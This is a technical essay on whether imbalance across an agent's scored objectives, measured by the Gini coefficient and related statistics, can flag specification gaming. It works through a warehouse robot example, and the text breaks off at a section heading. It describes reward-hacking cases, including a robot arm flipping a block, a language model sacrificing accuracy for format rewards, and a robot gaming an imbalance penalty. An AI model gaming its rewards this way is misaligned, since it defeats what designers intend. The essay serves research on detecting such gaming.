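# Imbalance Between an Agent's Own Objectives as a Sign of Specification Gaming

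## Agents with several objectives, and the argument from imbalance to gaming

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward. Designers usually care about several things at once. The operator of a reservoir wants electricity, water for irrigation and a low risk of floods, and a company that trains a language model may want answers that are both correct and short. Each separately scored quantity is called an objective, and an agent can do very well on one objective while its performance on the others declines. This imbalance looks suspicious because it resembles the well-known problem of specification gaming (also called reward hacking), in which an agent scores well on the stated objective and does worse on the intended one. If the resemblance is reliable, a simple measure of imbalance across one agent's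 objectives, such as the Gini coefficient that economists apply to incomes, could serve as an easily computed warning of gaming.

### The reward vector and the single number

Suppose a warehouse robot carries parcels from the shelves to a loading bay. Its operator scores each working day from 0 to 1 on four objectives: speed, care of parcels, battery use (where 1 means low use) and distance kept from people. The list of these four scores is the robot's reward vector. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) treats this vector as the crucial difference between ordinary and multi-objective reinforcement learning. At each step the agent takes, a multi-objective reward function returns one number for each of two or more objectives, while an ordinary one returns a single number. A policy, the rule the agent uses to choose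 its actions, therefore has a vector of expected long-run scores instead of a single value.

Three policies for the robot might score as follows.

| Policy | Speed | Parcel care | Battery use | Distance from people | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detour | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Shortcut | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| Hesitant detour | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.69 |

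The robot keeps to empty aisles on the detour. The hesitant detour also follows the empty aisles, but with needless stops. The shortcut goes straight through the packing area, which saves time and battery charge but brings the robot close to the people who work there.

Most training algorithms can improve only a single number, so someone has to choose a function, called the aggregation rule, that turns the vector into one. The usual choice is a weighted sum with weights that add up to 1. Under equal weights, the detour and the shortcut tie at 0.75. With a weight of 0.4 on speed and 0.2 on each of the other objectives, the shortcut scores higher, by 0.80 to 0.74. If distance from people gets the 0.4 instead, the detour scores higher, by 0.76 to 0.64. According to Hayes and colleagues, engineers in practice guess at a combined reward, train the agent, look at what it does, and guess again until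 the behaviour seems acceptable.

Some policies can be compared without weighting the objectives. One policy Pareto-dominates another if it scores at least as well on every objective and strictly better on at least one, as the detour does compared with the hesitant detour. Neither the detour nor the shortcut dominates the other, since the shortcut scores better on three objectives and worse on the fourth. The policies that no other policy dominates form the Pareto front, where improving one objective worsens another. Here the front consists of the detour and the shortcut, and choosing between them requires the operator to say more about what they want.

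A policy on the Pareto front is not necessarily a good one. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) points out that classical multi-objective theory treats the specified objectives as legitimate quantities to trade off. A charge of hacking, however, concerns the true reward, which measures what the designer wants and is usually not fully available during training.

The total reward can also rise while performance on one objective collapses. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, trace this to what they call profile aliasing, in which different combinations of rewards have the same total. Under equal weights, the vectors [1, 0, 0] and [0, 1, 0] have the same total, although in a mathematics task one might represent a correct answer in the wrong format and the other a wrong answer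 in the right format. In one of their runs, which rewarded a language model equally for accuracy, format and length, the total rose from 1.445 to 1.973 between training steps 35 and 40 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. By subtraction, the average of the format and length rewards rose from about 0.59 to about 0.94. An engineer watching only the total would have thought the run was going well. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons on reinforcement learning, reports a similar divergence around step 1302 of a run with five reward components. It attributes this to the linear sum, in which each component adds to the total independently, so a model can keep collecting the easy rewards while correctness declines.

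Keeping an agent's scores on its objectives as a vector at least shows which objectives its points came from. Hayes and colleagues imagine a household robot that has smashed a vase. From a single value function, an engineer learns only that swerving would have lowered the value by 3.451. From separate objectives, the engineer might learn that swerving would have removed nearly all risk to the vase but added half a percentage point to the chance of hitting the family dog. Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert, in *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, hope that with enough objectives, each one will also act as a safety check on the others.

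A reward vector also has to be measured over a stated time span. Hayes and colleagues distinguish a traveller who wants cost and comfort balanced over many journeys from one who wants them balanced on every journey, and the two need different methods. If the robot takes the shortcut on half its days and creeps along the outer wall on the other half, scoring 0.40, 0.70, 0.50 and 1.00 on those slower days, its average vector is 0.70, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60. That average looks fairly even, although the scores were uneven on every single day.

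### What counts as gaming

Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, a post from the AI company DeepMind, describe gaming as behaviour that satisfies the literal objective but misses the outcome its designer intended. Their opening example comes from a 2017 paper by Popov and colleagues, who wanted a robot arm to place a red Lego block on top of a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face while the arm was not touching the block. Instead of picking up the block and stacking it, which is fairly difficult, the arm flipped it over, which raised its bottom face and earned the reward. Krakovna and colleagues note that a fuller specification would also have required the top face to be above the bottom face and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block.

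Krakovna and colleagues say the learning algorithm worked as it should, because it found an unexpected way to get high reward. The same ability produced Move 37, the celebrated move that DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played in its second game against Lee Sedol. They place the flipped block and Move 37 on one spectrum and concede that they have no objective way to tell such solutions apart, which is one reason to want a detector.

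The formal definition in common use comes from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. Call the reward that the agent optimises the proxy, and write J(π) for the return, or total reward, that a policy π can expect. A proxy and a true reward are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

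A proxy is hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone earns more proxy reward than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen but is worth less to the owner. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is not hackable, because no change in which rooms are cleaned raises the proxy reward and lowers the value to the owner.

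The warehouse robot fits the definition even though its reward omits no objective. Suppose the proxy is the sum that puts a weight of 0.4 on speed, while the operator's real priorities put that weight on distance from people. Switching from the detour to the shortcut then raises the proxy return from 0.74 to 0.80 and lowers the true return from 0.76 to 0.64. The reward vector contains accurate scores for all four objectives, and only the weights are wrong.

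Hackability is a very easy condition to meet. Skalse and colleagues prove that when the policy set includes all stochastic policies (those that choose actions with some randomness), a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does or if one of the two rewards is trivial, rating every policy the same. They add that a hackable proxy is far from guaranteed to lead to hacking. A detector has to find gaming that has already happened, so the definition in *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) suits it better. This definition starts with a base policy, such as ordinary human driving in a traffic simulation, and requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward over the behaviour that this policy produces. Hacking has occurred if optimising the proxy then takes the true reward below what the base policy achieved. The correlation requirement excludes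 cases such as an agent trained on the negative of the true reward, which will do badly but has not exploited a reasonable proxy.

Both definitions refer to the true reward, which nobody can write down in most applications. Researchers instead use a held-out measure, a test of performance that the agent is not trained on, but good ones are expensive. A dispersion statistic, any number that measures how unequal the entries of a reward vector are, needs only the scores that training already produces.

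### Objectives are not agents

Inequality statistics are already established in reinforcement learning, but in studies of several agents. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017) defines the equality of a group as one minus the Gini coefficient of its members' returns. The Gini coefficient is 0 when all shares are equal and approaches 1 when one member of a large group has everything. More recently, *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) reports the coefficient alongside the level of cooperation and the average stock of resources.

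*Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) uses a game called Harvest, in which agents pick apples that grow back more slowly when few are left nearby. In some runs, one agent never learned to pick apples. The group's total reward rose because one fewer agent was straining the supply, so these runs looked like successful cooperation when judged by the total alone. The researchers dropped such runs from their main results, and in a further analysis they multiplied the collective reward by one minus the Gini coefficient to penalize unequal rewards. When they trained agents directly on the collective reward in a second game, Cleanup, every solution that scored above 20 points also left at least one agent with no reward.

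As with the warehouse robot, the total looks healthy although one of the values behind it has collapsed. But different agents' apples are counted in the same unit, whereas speed and battery charge are not. The statistic also has a different use in the two settings. Jaques and colleagues used equality as part of the standard for judging the outcome, so a run in which one agent got nothing counted as worse for that reason. Fairness isn't a reason to balance a single agent's objectives, so a high dispersion statistic across them (imbalance, from here on) matters as evidence that something else has gone wrong. The imbalance may be dominance, with one objective far above the rest, or neglect, with one far below, as distance from people is when the robot takes the shortcut.

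### The argument

Pihlakas (2025), in *Black-box interpretability methodology blueprint*, has proposed something close to such an alarm for language models. His planned "Runaway Index" would score a model partly by how often, and how early in a long task, its goals fall out of balance; the other ingredients are breaches of target ranges and bursts of self-imitation. The failures that prompted it, which Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, document, arose without training on an explicit reward, and he says only that they somewhat resemble reward hacking. The step from imbalance to gaming therefore needs an argument of its own. Its premises are these:

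1. The goals that the agent sacrifices are among those that somebody measures.
2. The objectives can be put on a common scale.
3. Gaming makes the scores uneven.
4. Behaviour that is not gaming leaves the scores fairly even.
5. The statistic stays informative once people act on it.

Therefore, high imbalance makes gaming likely enough to deserve a closer look, but it does not prove gaming.

The argument needs premise 1 because no dispersion statistic can detect a loss in something unscored. The block-flipping arm was rewarded only for height, so its vector had one entry and nothing to compare it with. If the warehouse robot saved time by leaving pallets in front of the fire exit, all four of its scores could stay high.

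Without premise 2, how imbalanced a policy looks depends on the choice of units. Suppose the operator divides the robot's usual clearance by 5 metres to get the distance score, capped at 1. The shortcut's score of 0.20 then means a clearance of 1 metre, and the detour's 0.80 means 4 metres. If the operator divided by 1.25 metres instead, the shortcut would score 0.80 on distance and the detour 1.00. The gap between best and worst objective would shrink from 0.80 to 0.20 for the shortcut and grow from 0.10 to 0.30 for the detour. The detour would then be the more imbalanced policy, even though the robot's behaviour had not changed.

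Premises 3 and 4 carry the inference itself, and neither is enough alone. From "gaming makes the scores uneven" and "these scores are uneven" it does not follow that the agent is gaming, any more than a wet street proves rain in a town that washes its streets. In terms of probability, a high reading multiplies the odds of gaming by

P(high imbalance | gaming) / P(high imbalance | no gaming).

Premise 3 is that the numerator is large. If it fails, the alarm misses cases of gaming (false negatives). Premise 4 is that the denominator is small. If it fails, the alarm goes off for agents that are doing what their designers want (false positives). If high readings turned up in 80 per cent of gaming runs and 10 per cent of the others, one such reading would multiply the odds of gaming by eight. If they turned up in 80 per cent of both groups, a high reading would not change the odds. The statistic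 uses only four numbers, and a robot making urgent medical deliveries, with the aisles cleared of staff for an hour, might produce nearly the same four as one that exploits a badly weighted speed score.

Premise 5 is needed because an alarm is useful only if somebody responds to it. Engineers may discard runs with high imbalance, change the weights, or add a penalty on imbalance to the reward. Each response changes which agents exist and what they learned to do, so the link between imbalance and gaming must still hold among agents selected for balance. For instance, an operator who penalises the gap between a robot's best and worst scores rewards it for any easy way to raise the worst one. If that score is average distance from people, the robot could raise it by parking in an empty corner for part of the day.

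## The dispersion statistics and what each can see

The Gini coefficient and the variance can rank the same two agents in opposite orders, so "high imbalance" has no definite meaning until someone picks a formula. The formula also determines whether an alarm is more sensitive to dominance or to neglect, and several popular formulas do not distinguish between them.

### The formulas

Let x₁, …, x_K be an agent's scores on its K objectives, and let μ be their mean. Everything below assumes that no score is negative and that all scores are on the same scale, as premise 2 requires.

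The variance is the average squared distance from the mean:

V = (1/K) Σ (xᵢ − μ)²

Its square root is the standard deviation. Dividing the standard deviation by the mean gives the coefficient of variation, which expresses the spread as a fraction of the typical score:

CV = √V / μ

The gap is the highest score minus the lowest. An engineer can see from it at once which two objectives are furthest apart, but it leaves out the scores in between.

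The Gini coefficient compares every objective with every other. Cowell (2006), in *Inequality*, a survey written for a dictionary of economics, gives it as

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2K²μ)

The Gini coefficient is the average absolute difference between the values of two objectives picked at random, divided by twice the mean. Danassis, Wiedemair and Faltings (2021), in *Improving Multi-agent Coordination by Learning to Estimate Contention*, use an equivalent expression to measure fairness between agents, with one entry per agent instead of one per objective.

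Jain's index comes from computer networking, where engineers wanted to know how evenly a network served its users:

J = (Σ xᵢ)² / (K Σ xᵢ²) = 1 / (1 + CV²)

Unlike the other statistics, Jain's index rises as the scores become more equal. It is 1 when all the scores are equal and 1/K when one of the K objectives has everything. Jain, Chiu and Hawe (1984), in *A Quantitative Measure Of Fairness And Discrimination For Resource Allocation*, wanted a number that people could read as a percentage. If 10 people out of 100 get two dollars each and the rest get nothing, the index is 0.10, the fraction of people who got anything. The squared coefficient of variation here is 9, which is harder to interpret.

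The economist Henri Theil introduced two indices based on logarithms:

T = (1/K) Σ (xᵢ/μ) ln(xᵢ/μ)

L = −(1/K) Σ ln(xᵢ/μ)

T is 0 when all scores are equal and reaches ln K when all but one of the K scores are 0. A score of 0 adds nothing to T but makes L infinite.

The Atkinson index has a parameter ε, greater than 0, that sets how heavily low scores count:

Atkinson(ε) = 1 − [(1/K) Σ (xᵢ/μ)^(1−ε)]^(1/(1−ε))

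This formula is undefined at ε = 1, so its limit is used instead, which is 1 minus the ratio of the geometric mean of the scores to their arithmetic mean. For incomes, an index of 0.12 means that someone whose aversion to inequality is ε would accept a 12 per cent smaller total if it were split equally.

These formulas measure different things depending on which numbers they are applied to. *SAW* (2026), which concerns training language models on several rewards, computes a coefficient of variation for each reward separately, across a batch of sampled responses. That measures how much the responses differ on one objective, whereas imbalance in the sense used here is variation across objectives. If every response scored 0.9 for format and 0.1 for accuracy, the coefficient would be 0 for each reward but 0.8 across the two objectives.

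### Dominance and neglect

Three more policies for the warehouse robot each have a mean score of 0.45. Their scores are listed in the order speed, parcel care, battery use and distance from people. Policy A, (0.9, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3), is fast but poor at everything else, which is dominance. Policy B, (0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.0), does passably on three objectives but keeps no distance from people, which is neglect. Policy D, (0.7, 0.7, 0.2, 0.2), is fast and gentle with parcels but drains the battery and gets too close to staff.

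| Statistic | A (dominance) | B (neglect) | D (two high, two low) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0.0675 | 0.0675 | 0.0625 |
| Coefficient of variation | 0.577 | 0.577 | 0.556 |
| Gap | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.278 |
| Jain's index (1 = even) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.764 |
| Theil T | 0.144 | 0.288 | 0.163 |
| Atkinson, ε = 1 | 0.12 | 1 | 0.17 |

The first five rows are identical for A and B, although an operator would easily tell a robot that hurries from one that brushes past people. A has one score 0.45 above the mean and three 0.15 below it, while B has one 0.45 below and three 0.15 above. Subtracting each of A's scores from 0.9 reflects them about their mean and gives B's scores in a different order. The variance squares the deviations, which removes their signs. The gap and the Gini coefficient use only the sizes of differences between scores, which reflection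 doesn't change. The mean is also the same, so dividing by it doesn't separate the two policies.

Jain's reading of his index as a percentage is also misleading here. On that reading, a value of 0.75 means that the robot serves three of its four objectives, which is true of B but not of A.

The Atkinson index with ε = 1 does separate A from B. The geometric mean of A's scores is about 0.395, so its index is 1 − 0.395/0.45, or about 0.12. B contains a zero, so its geometric mean is 0 and its index is 1, the maximum. Theil's T is also twice as high for B.

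A family of indices that Cowell describes, called generalised entropy, shows where the switch occurs:

GE(α) = [(1/K) Σ (xᵢ/μ)^α − 1] / (α² − α)

The formula becomes Theil's T as α approaches 1 and L as α approaches 0. At α = 2 it equals half the squared coefficient of variation, and A and B tie. B has the higher value when α is below 2, and A does when α is above 2. At α = 3, for example, the values are 0.204 for A and 0.130 for B. An engineer worried about a single runaway objective could therefore use a large α, and one worried about an abandoned objective could use a small α.

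Lambert and Zheng (2010), in *On the Consistent Measurement of Attainment and Shortfall Inequality*, prove that no index in a broad class can treat high and low scores symmetrically and also give extra weight to differences at the low end. They study variables with a maximum, such as health, which a researcher can record either as attainment or as shortfall from the maximum. The class contains every index that averages some smooth, strictly convex function u of each deviation from the mean. Such an index always ranks distributions the same way, whether they are recorded as attainments or as shortfalls, if and only if u(z) = u(−z), as for the variance, where u squares the deviation.

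This result matters in practice because some engineers log scores and others log errors. Consider a well-behaved robot with scores (1.0, 0.9, 0.9, 0.8). Its Gini coefficient is about 0.04, far below A's 0.25. Its shortfalls from 1 are (0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2), with a Gini of 0.375, while A's shortfalls have a Gini of only 0.20. The well-behaved robot now looks more imbalanced than A, because its average shortfall is tiny and the Gini divides by the average. The variance is the same for scores and shortfalls, at 0.005 for the well-behaved robot and 0.0675 for A. Erreygers (2009), in *Can a single indicator measure both attainment and shortfall inequality?*, derives relatives of the Gini and the coefficient of variation that avoid the problem.

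The Atkinson index's sensitivity to neglect makes it unstable when a score is near zero. If B's distance score rose from 0 to 0.01, a difference of 5 centimetres under the operator's original scaling, the index with ε = 1 would fall from 1 to 0.52. With that parameter, the index also equals 1 for both (0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0) and (0.9, 0, 0, 0). A smaller ε makes the index more stable. With ε = 0.5, it is 0.07 for A and 0.25 for B, and the same 5-centimetre change would lower B's value only to 0.19. Another option is to keep a symmetric statistic and report two distances with it, from the mean up to the best score and from the mean down to the worst. These are 0.45 and 0.15 for A, and 0.15 and 0.45 for B.

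### When the statistics disagree

Policy D has a higher Gini coefficient than policy A, but a lower variance and a smaller gap. Flagging policies with a Gini above 0.26 would therefore catch D but not A, while flagging those with a variance above 0.065 would catch A but not D.

A has the higher variance because its speed score is so far from the mean that it supplies three quarters of the total squared deviation. D has the higher Gini because the Gini adds up differences between pairs without squaring them. A has three pairs that differ by 0.6, for a total of 1.8, and D has four pairs that differ by 0.5, for a total of 2.0.

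Cowell's survey gives a general test for when such disagreements can arise. It uses the Lorenz curve, which plots the share of an agent's total score that comes from its lowest-scoring objective, its lowest two, and so on. If two agents have the same mean score and one agent's curve lies above the other's throughout, every index that obeys the principle of transfers (moving some score from a lower objective to a higher one must raise the index) ranks the agent with the higher curve as less unequal. The shares for the lowest one, two and three objectives are 17, 33 and 50 per cent for A, and 11, 22 and 61 per cent for D. D's curve is below A's at the first two points and above it at the third, so the curves cross and the indices can rank the two agents differently.

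The gap between the highest and lowest values doesn't change when only the values between them do. Jain and colleagues criticize a similar statistic, the ratio of the lowest value to the highest, for the same reason. Allocations of 1, 3 and 5 dollars and of 1, 4 and 5 dollars both give a ratio of one fifth.

Four of the seven statistics in the table rank D as more even than A, but that majority does not settle the matter, because three of the four (the variance, the coefficient of variation and Jain's index) are the same measurement in different forms whenever the means are equal. A team that computes all seven and reports whichever best separates its known cases of gaming will also overstate how well its detector works, because one of the seven may do well by luck. It is safer to choose the statistic in advance, according to whether dominance or neglect would do more harm.

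### Few objectives

Inequality statistics grew up with populations of thousands or millions, while an agent may have two objectives or ten. If one objective has the whole total and the rest have nothing, the Gini coefficient comes to

G = (K − 1)/K

which is its highest possible value. That is 0.5 for two objectives, 0.75 for four and 0.9 for ten. A reading of 0.5 therefore means the most extreme imbalance possible in an agent with two objectives and something less extreme in an agent with ten.

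Some economists multiply the coefficient by K/(K − 1) so that its maximum is always 1. Sethi (2023), in *Notes on the Gini Coefficient*, explains the dispute over this rescaling and concludes that neither version is uniquely correct. The rescaled version gives the same value whether one person has all the income in a group of two or in a group of two thousand, although income seems far more concentrated in the larger group. The ordinary version gives one half both when one person out of two is rich and when a thousand people out of two thousand are equally rich. The choice doesn't affect the ranking of agents that share the same four objectives, because rescaling multiplies every value by 4/3. It matters when an engineer applies one threshold to agents with different numbers of objectives.

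Deltas (2003) shows in *The Small-Sample Bias of the Gini Coefficient* that the ordinary Gini coefficient tends to understate inequality in small populations whose incomes come from any of three common distributions. This bias applies to a reward vector if its few objectives stand in for a longer list of things the designer cares about.

The Gini coefficient has a lower maximum when an agent neglects one objective than when one objective dominates. If one objective scores 0 and all the others have the same score, the Gini is exactly 1/K, whatever that score is, as in B's reading of 0.25. With ten objectives, an agent that completely abandons one and treats the other nine equally has a Gini of only 0.10, while the gap still equals the full common score. Splitting a reward into more components therefore makes the Gini less sensitive to the collapse of any one of them.

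The Gini is limited further when every score lies between 0 and 1. It then cannot exceed 1 − μ, because an agent can reach a high average only by doing well on most objectives. The shortcut through the packing area averages 0.75, so its Gini can be at most 0.25, and it is 0.20. Policy A has a higher Gini, 0.25, even though its gap is smaller (0.6 against 0.8). The Gini alone would therefore rank the mediocre robot as more imbalanced than the able one that endangers staff.

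With only two objectives, scored a and b, most of the differences between the statistics vanish:

G = |a − b| / (2(a + b))

CV = |a − b| / (a + b) = 2G

J = 1 / (1 + 4G²)

With two objectives scored a and b, the Gini, Jain's index and the Atkinson index depend only on the ratio of a to b, so they rank every case the same way once Jain's index is reversed. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) reports both the Gini and Jain's index for groups of agents. For a language model with one score for correctness and one for brevity, reporting both would add no information. The Atkinson index has no special advantage here either, because one score can be above the mean only if the other is below it, so dominance by one objective is the same as neglect of the other.

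The gap and the Gini can still rank pairs of scores differently, because only the Gini divides by the mean. Scores of 0.9 and 0.6 have a gap of 0.3 and a Gini of 0.10. Scores of 0.3 and 0.1 have a smaller gap, 0.2, but a higher Gini, 0.25.

With three objectives, the Gini equals two thirds of the gap divided by the total, so the middle score affects it only through the total. The vectors (0.9, 0.3, 0.3) and (0.8, 0.5, 0.2) both have a total of 1.5, a gap of 0.6 and a Gini of 0.27, but their variances are 0.08 and 0.06.

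### Noise looks like imbalance

An engineer can only estimate an agent's true average scores from a limited number of episodes (complete runs of the task, such as the robot's working days). Random errors in the estimates push them apart more often than they pull them together, so noise raises dispersion statistics on average.

Suppose two objectives have exactly equal true means, and each estimate carries an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation s. The difference between the two estimates is then normal with standard deviation s√2. The average size of a normal variable centred on 0 is √(2/π) times its standard deviation, so the expected gap is

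s√2 × √(2/π) = 2s/√π ≈ 1.13s

although the true gap is 0. More objectives give chance more opportunities. The expected gap is about 2.06s for four equal objectives and 3.08s for ten.

If the robot's score on each objective varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 0.10, its four-day average has a standard deviation of s = 0.05. A perfectly balanced robot would then show an expected gap of about 0.10 across its four objectives. After 100 days, s falls to 0.01 and the expected gap to about 0.02. The same robot looks five times as imbalanced on the shorter test, so gaps from tests of different lengths are not comparable. The Gini also depends on how well the agent does. With s = 0.05, noise alone produces a Gini of about 0.04 when all four true scores are 0.5 and about 0.11 when they are all 0.2, so weak agents will tend to look more imbalanced even when their true scores are equal.

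*Beyond the Mean* (2026) uses the Gini coefficient to measure how unevenly a language model's success is spread over different problems. It finds that its own training method, MMPO, gives a lower coefficient than the established method GRPO at every filter setting tried. Each success rate is estimated from 16 sampled responses, so the standard error is 0.125 for a problem that the model solves half the time. Sampling noise alone would make the measured success rates of two such problems differ by about 0.14 on average. Both methods had the same number of samples, so the comparison between them is much more reliable than either coefficient alone.

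Researchers who measure performance gaps between groups of people face the same bias. *Artificial Intelligence/Operations Research Workshop 2 Report Out* (2023) notes that the variance, the average absolute deviation and the largest absolute deviation all overstate the true disparity. For the variance, it gives a correction dating to the statistician William Cochran in 1954, which subtracts the average squared standard error of the scores and reports 0 if the result is negative. The subtraction is exact on average for a variance that divides by K − 1. The formula above divides by K, so the correct amount to subtract is only (K − 1)/K as large. Rounding negative results up to 0 brings back a little of the upward bias.

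Errors in one agent's scores are rarely independent, however. When a conveyor breaks down, all the robot's scores for that day may fall together, which leaves the differences between them nearly unchanged. A correlation of 0.5 between two errors reduces the expected gap from 1.13s to 0.80s. If the robot instead comes closest to people on its fastest days, the errors tend to have opposite signs, and a correlation of −0.5 raises the expected gap to 1.38s.

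Bootstrapping accounts for these correlations without a formula. From 100 recorded days, a computer draws 100 days at random with replacement, so some days appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps each day's four scores together, averages each score across the drawn days, and computes the statistic from the averages. It repeats this perhaps a thousand times. The spread of the results shows how much the statistic would vary from one test to another.

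Bootstrapping alone does not remove the upward bias. Resampling adds noise to data that are already noisy, so the bootstrap values tend to lie above the original value. The excess is a rough estimate of the bias, which the engineer can subtract. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) develops a "double-corrected" estimator for groups of people that builds on Cochran's correction and also accounts for the variability from bootstrapping.

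To test whether a gap could be pure chance, the engineer can shift each objective's scores so that all four averages are equal, then bootstrap the shifted data. The resulting gaps come from noise alone. If the observed gap is larger than 95 per cent of them, noise is a poor explanation for it. Checking whether an ordinary bootstrap interval includes 0 would not work, because a gap can't be negative and is almost never exactly 0.

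Resampling days tests only one trained robot. To test whether the training method tends to produce imbalanced robots, the engineer needs several runs with different random seeds (the numbers that fix the chance events in a training run) and has to resample whole runs, because a new seed can lead to a different policy. The engineer should compute the statistic for each run before averaging. If one robot favours speed and another favours distance, their average may look even.

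Averaging over days can also hide an imbalance, as it does for the robot that alternates between the shortcut and the outer wall. Bootstrapping its average scores would not reveal the daily imbalance, however many days the operator recorded. The operator also has to compute the gap for each day and allow for the extra noise in a single day's scores. With a daily standard deviation of 0.10, a robot whose four true scores were equal would still show an average daily gap of about 0.21.

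## Which axioms of inequality measurement carry over to objectives

Economists narrowed the choice of inequality index by writing down axioms, properties that any acceptable index must have. Much of this work goes back to the British economist Hugh Dalton. In *The Measurement of the Inequality of Incomes*, Dalton (1920) argued that unequal incomes matter because they waste potential welfare, just as uneven rainfall across a farming region wastes potential crops. He therefore rejected the idea that economists measure inequality in the same way that biologists measure variation in a physical trait. The axioms thus rest on assumptions about people and money. A Gini coefficient satisfies the same axioms whatever numbers go into it, but the reasons for requiring those axioms may not apply to speed and battery charge.

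### Anonymity

Cowell states anonymity, under the name of symmetry, as the requirement that

I(x₁, x₂, x₃, …, x_K) = I(x₂, x₁, x₃, …, x_K)

and likewise for every other reordering. If two people swap incomes, inequality stays the same. This is reasonable for incomes because it shouldn't matter who is who, and because economists first adjust for the differences that do matter. They divide a household's income by a number of equivalent adults, which can depend on its size and on the ages and health of its members, and only then compare it with another household's.

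Swapping the scores on two objectives can matter a great deal, even though it leaves the measured inequality unchanged. The warehouse robot's shortcut scores 0.90 on battery use and 0.20 on distance from people. If those two scores were swapped, the robot would drain its battery but stay well clear of the staff. Any sensible operator would prefer this, since recharging a robot is better than having it run into someone. Yet the Gini coefficient would still be 0.20, and every other statistic in the previous section would also stay the same.

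An obvious reply is to weight the objectives. Cowell notes that most indices have weighted versions, which economists use when households differ in size. With weights wᵢ that add up to 1 and a weighted mean μ = Σ wᵢxᵢ, the Gini coefficient becomes

G_w = Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢwⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2μ)

The weighted index does separate the two: with a weight of 0.4 on distance and 0.2 on each of the other objectives, the shortcut's Gini rises to 0.29, and the Gini of the robot with the swapped scores falls to 0.16.

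But it does so only if the weights are right. In the earlier example of hacking, the operator cared most about distance, but the reward put the 0.4 weight on speed. With the reward's own weights, the shortcut's Gini is 0.17, lower than the unweighted 0.20, so the mistake that made the shortcut worth taking would also make it look more balanced.

Weights in an inequality index also express importance somewhat differently than a designer would expect. In Cowell's survey, a household's weight is its share of the population, so a heavy weight on distance treats distance as a large group of people with identical incomes. Policy B from the previous section scores 0.6 on three objectives and 0 on distance. If distance has weight w, the variance is w(1 − w) × 0.36. This is 0.0675 under equal weights and 0.0864 when w is 0.4, but only 0.0576 when w is 0.8, because a population that is four fifths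 poor is fairly uniform. An operator who cared about almost nothing except distance would therefore get a weaker warning when the robot neglected it. The formula also gives the same variance for a robot that scores 0.6 on distance and 0 on everything else.

### Transfers

Dalton's principle of transfers is the central axiom. If xᵢ is less than xⱼ, then moving any amount δ > 0 from i to j must raise the index:

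I(…, xᵢ − δ, …, xⱼ + δ, …) > I(…, xᵢ, …, xⱼ, …)

Equivalently, a transfer from a richer person to a poorer one lowers inequality if it is smaller than the difference between their incomes. It lowers inequality most when it is half that difference, which makes the two incomes equal.

The principle is as useful for objectives as for incomes in testing whether a statistic overlooks anything. Dalton used it to reject the mean deviation, the average absolute distance from the mean, because taxing people just above the mean to give millionaires more could leave it unchanged. The same defect appears with Policy D, whose scores are (0.7, 0.7, 0.2, 0.2). If its distance score fell from 0.2 to 0 and its battery score rose from 0.2 to 0.4, the mean deviation would stay at 0.25, while the standard deviation and the Gini coefficient would both rise.

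The reason behind the principle is much harder to carry over. Dalton assumed that people's welfare adds up, that income produces welfare in the same way for everyone, and that each extra pound adds less welfare than the one before, so an equal split of a fixed total gives the most welfare. The second assumption fails for objectives, because the same score can be worth more on one objective than on another. Suppose an operator values each score at aᵢ ln xᵢ, with aᵢ equal to 0.4 for distance and 0.2 for each of the others. If the four scores must add up to 2, the best split makes each score proportional to its aᵢ, which gives 0.8 for distance and 0.4 for each of the others. The Gini coefficient of these ideal scores is 0.15, whereas an equal split would have a coefficient of 0.

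Trading one objective for another also differs from a transfer in Dalton's sense, in which one person receives exactly what another loses. A robot cannot move 0.1 from its speed score to its distance score. It can only change its policy, and on the Pareto front the layout of the warehouse determines how much speed it loses for a given gain in distance. Suppose the robot on the shortcut can raise its distance score from 0.20 to 0.30 only by slowing down, which lowers its speed score by 0.25. Its Gini coefficient would fall from 0.20 to 0.17, but its average score would also fall, from 0.75 to 0.71. Dalton warned that the principle of transfers is narrow, since it covers only cases in which the total income and the number of people stay constant. It does not apply to this change, and moves along a Pareto front rarely keep the total constant.

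*Distributional Orderings and the Transfer Principle* (Amiel and Cowell, 1996) argues that the standard version of the transfer principle may be inappropriate even for incomes, given how people perceive inequality.

### When Lorenz curves cross

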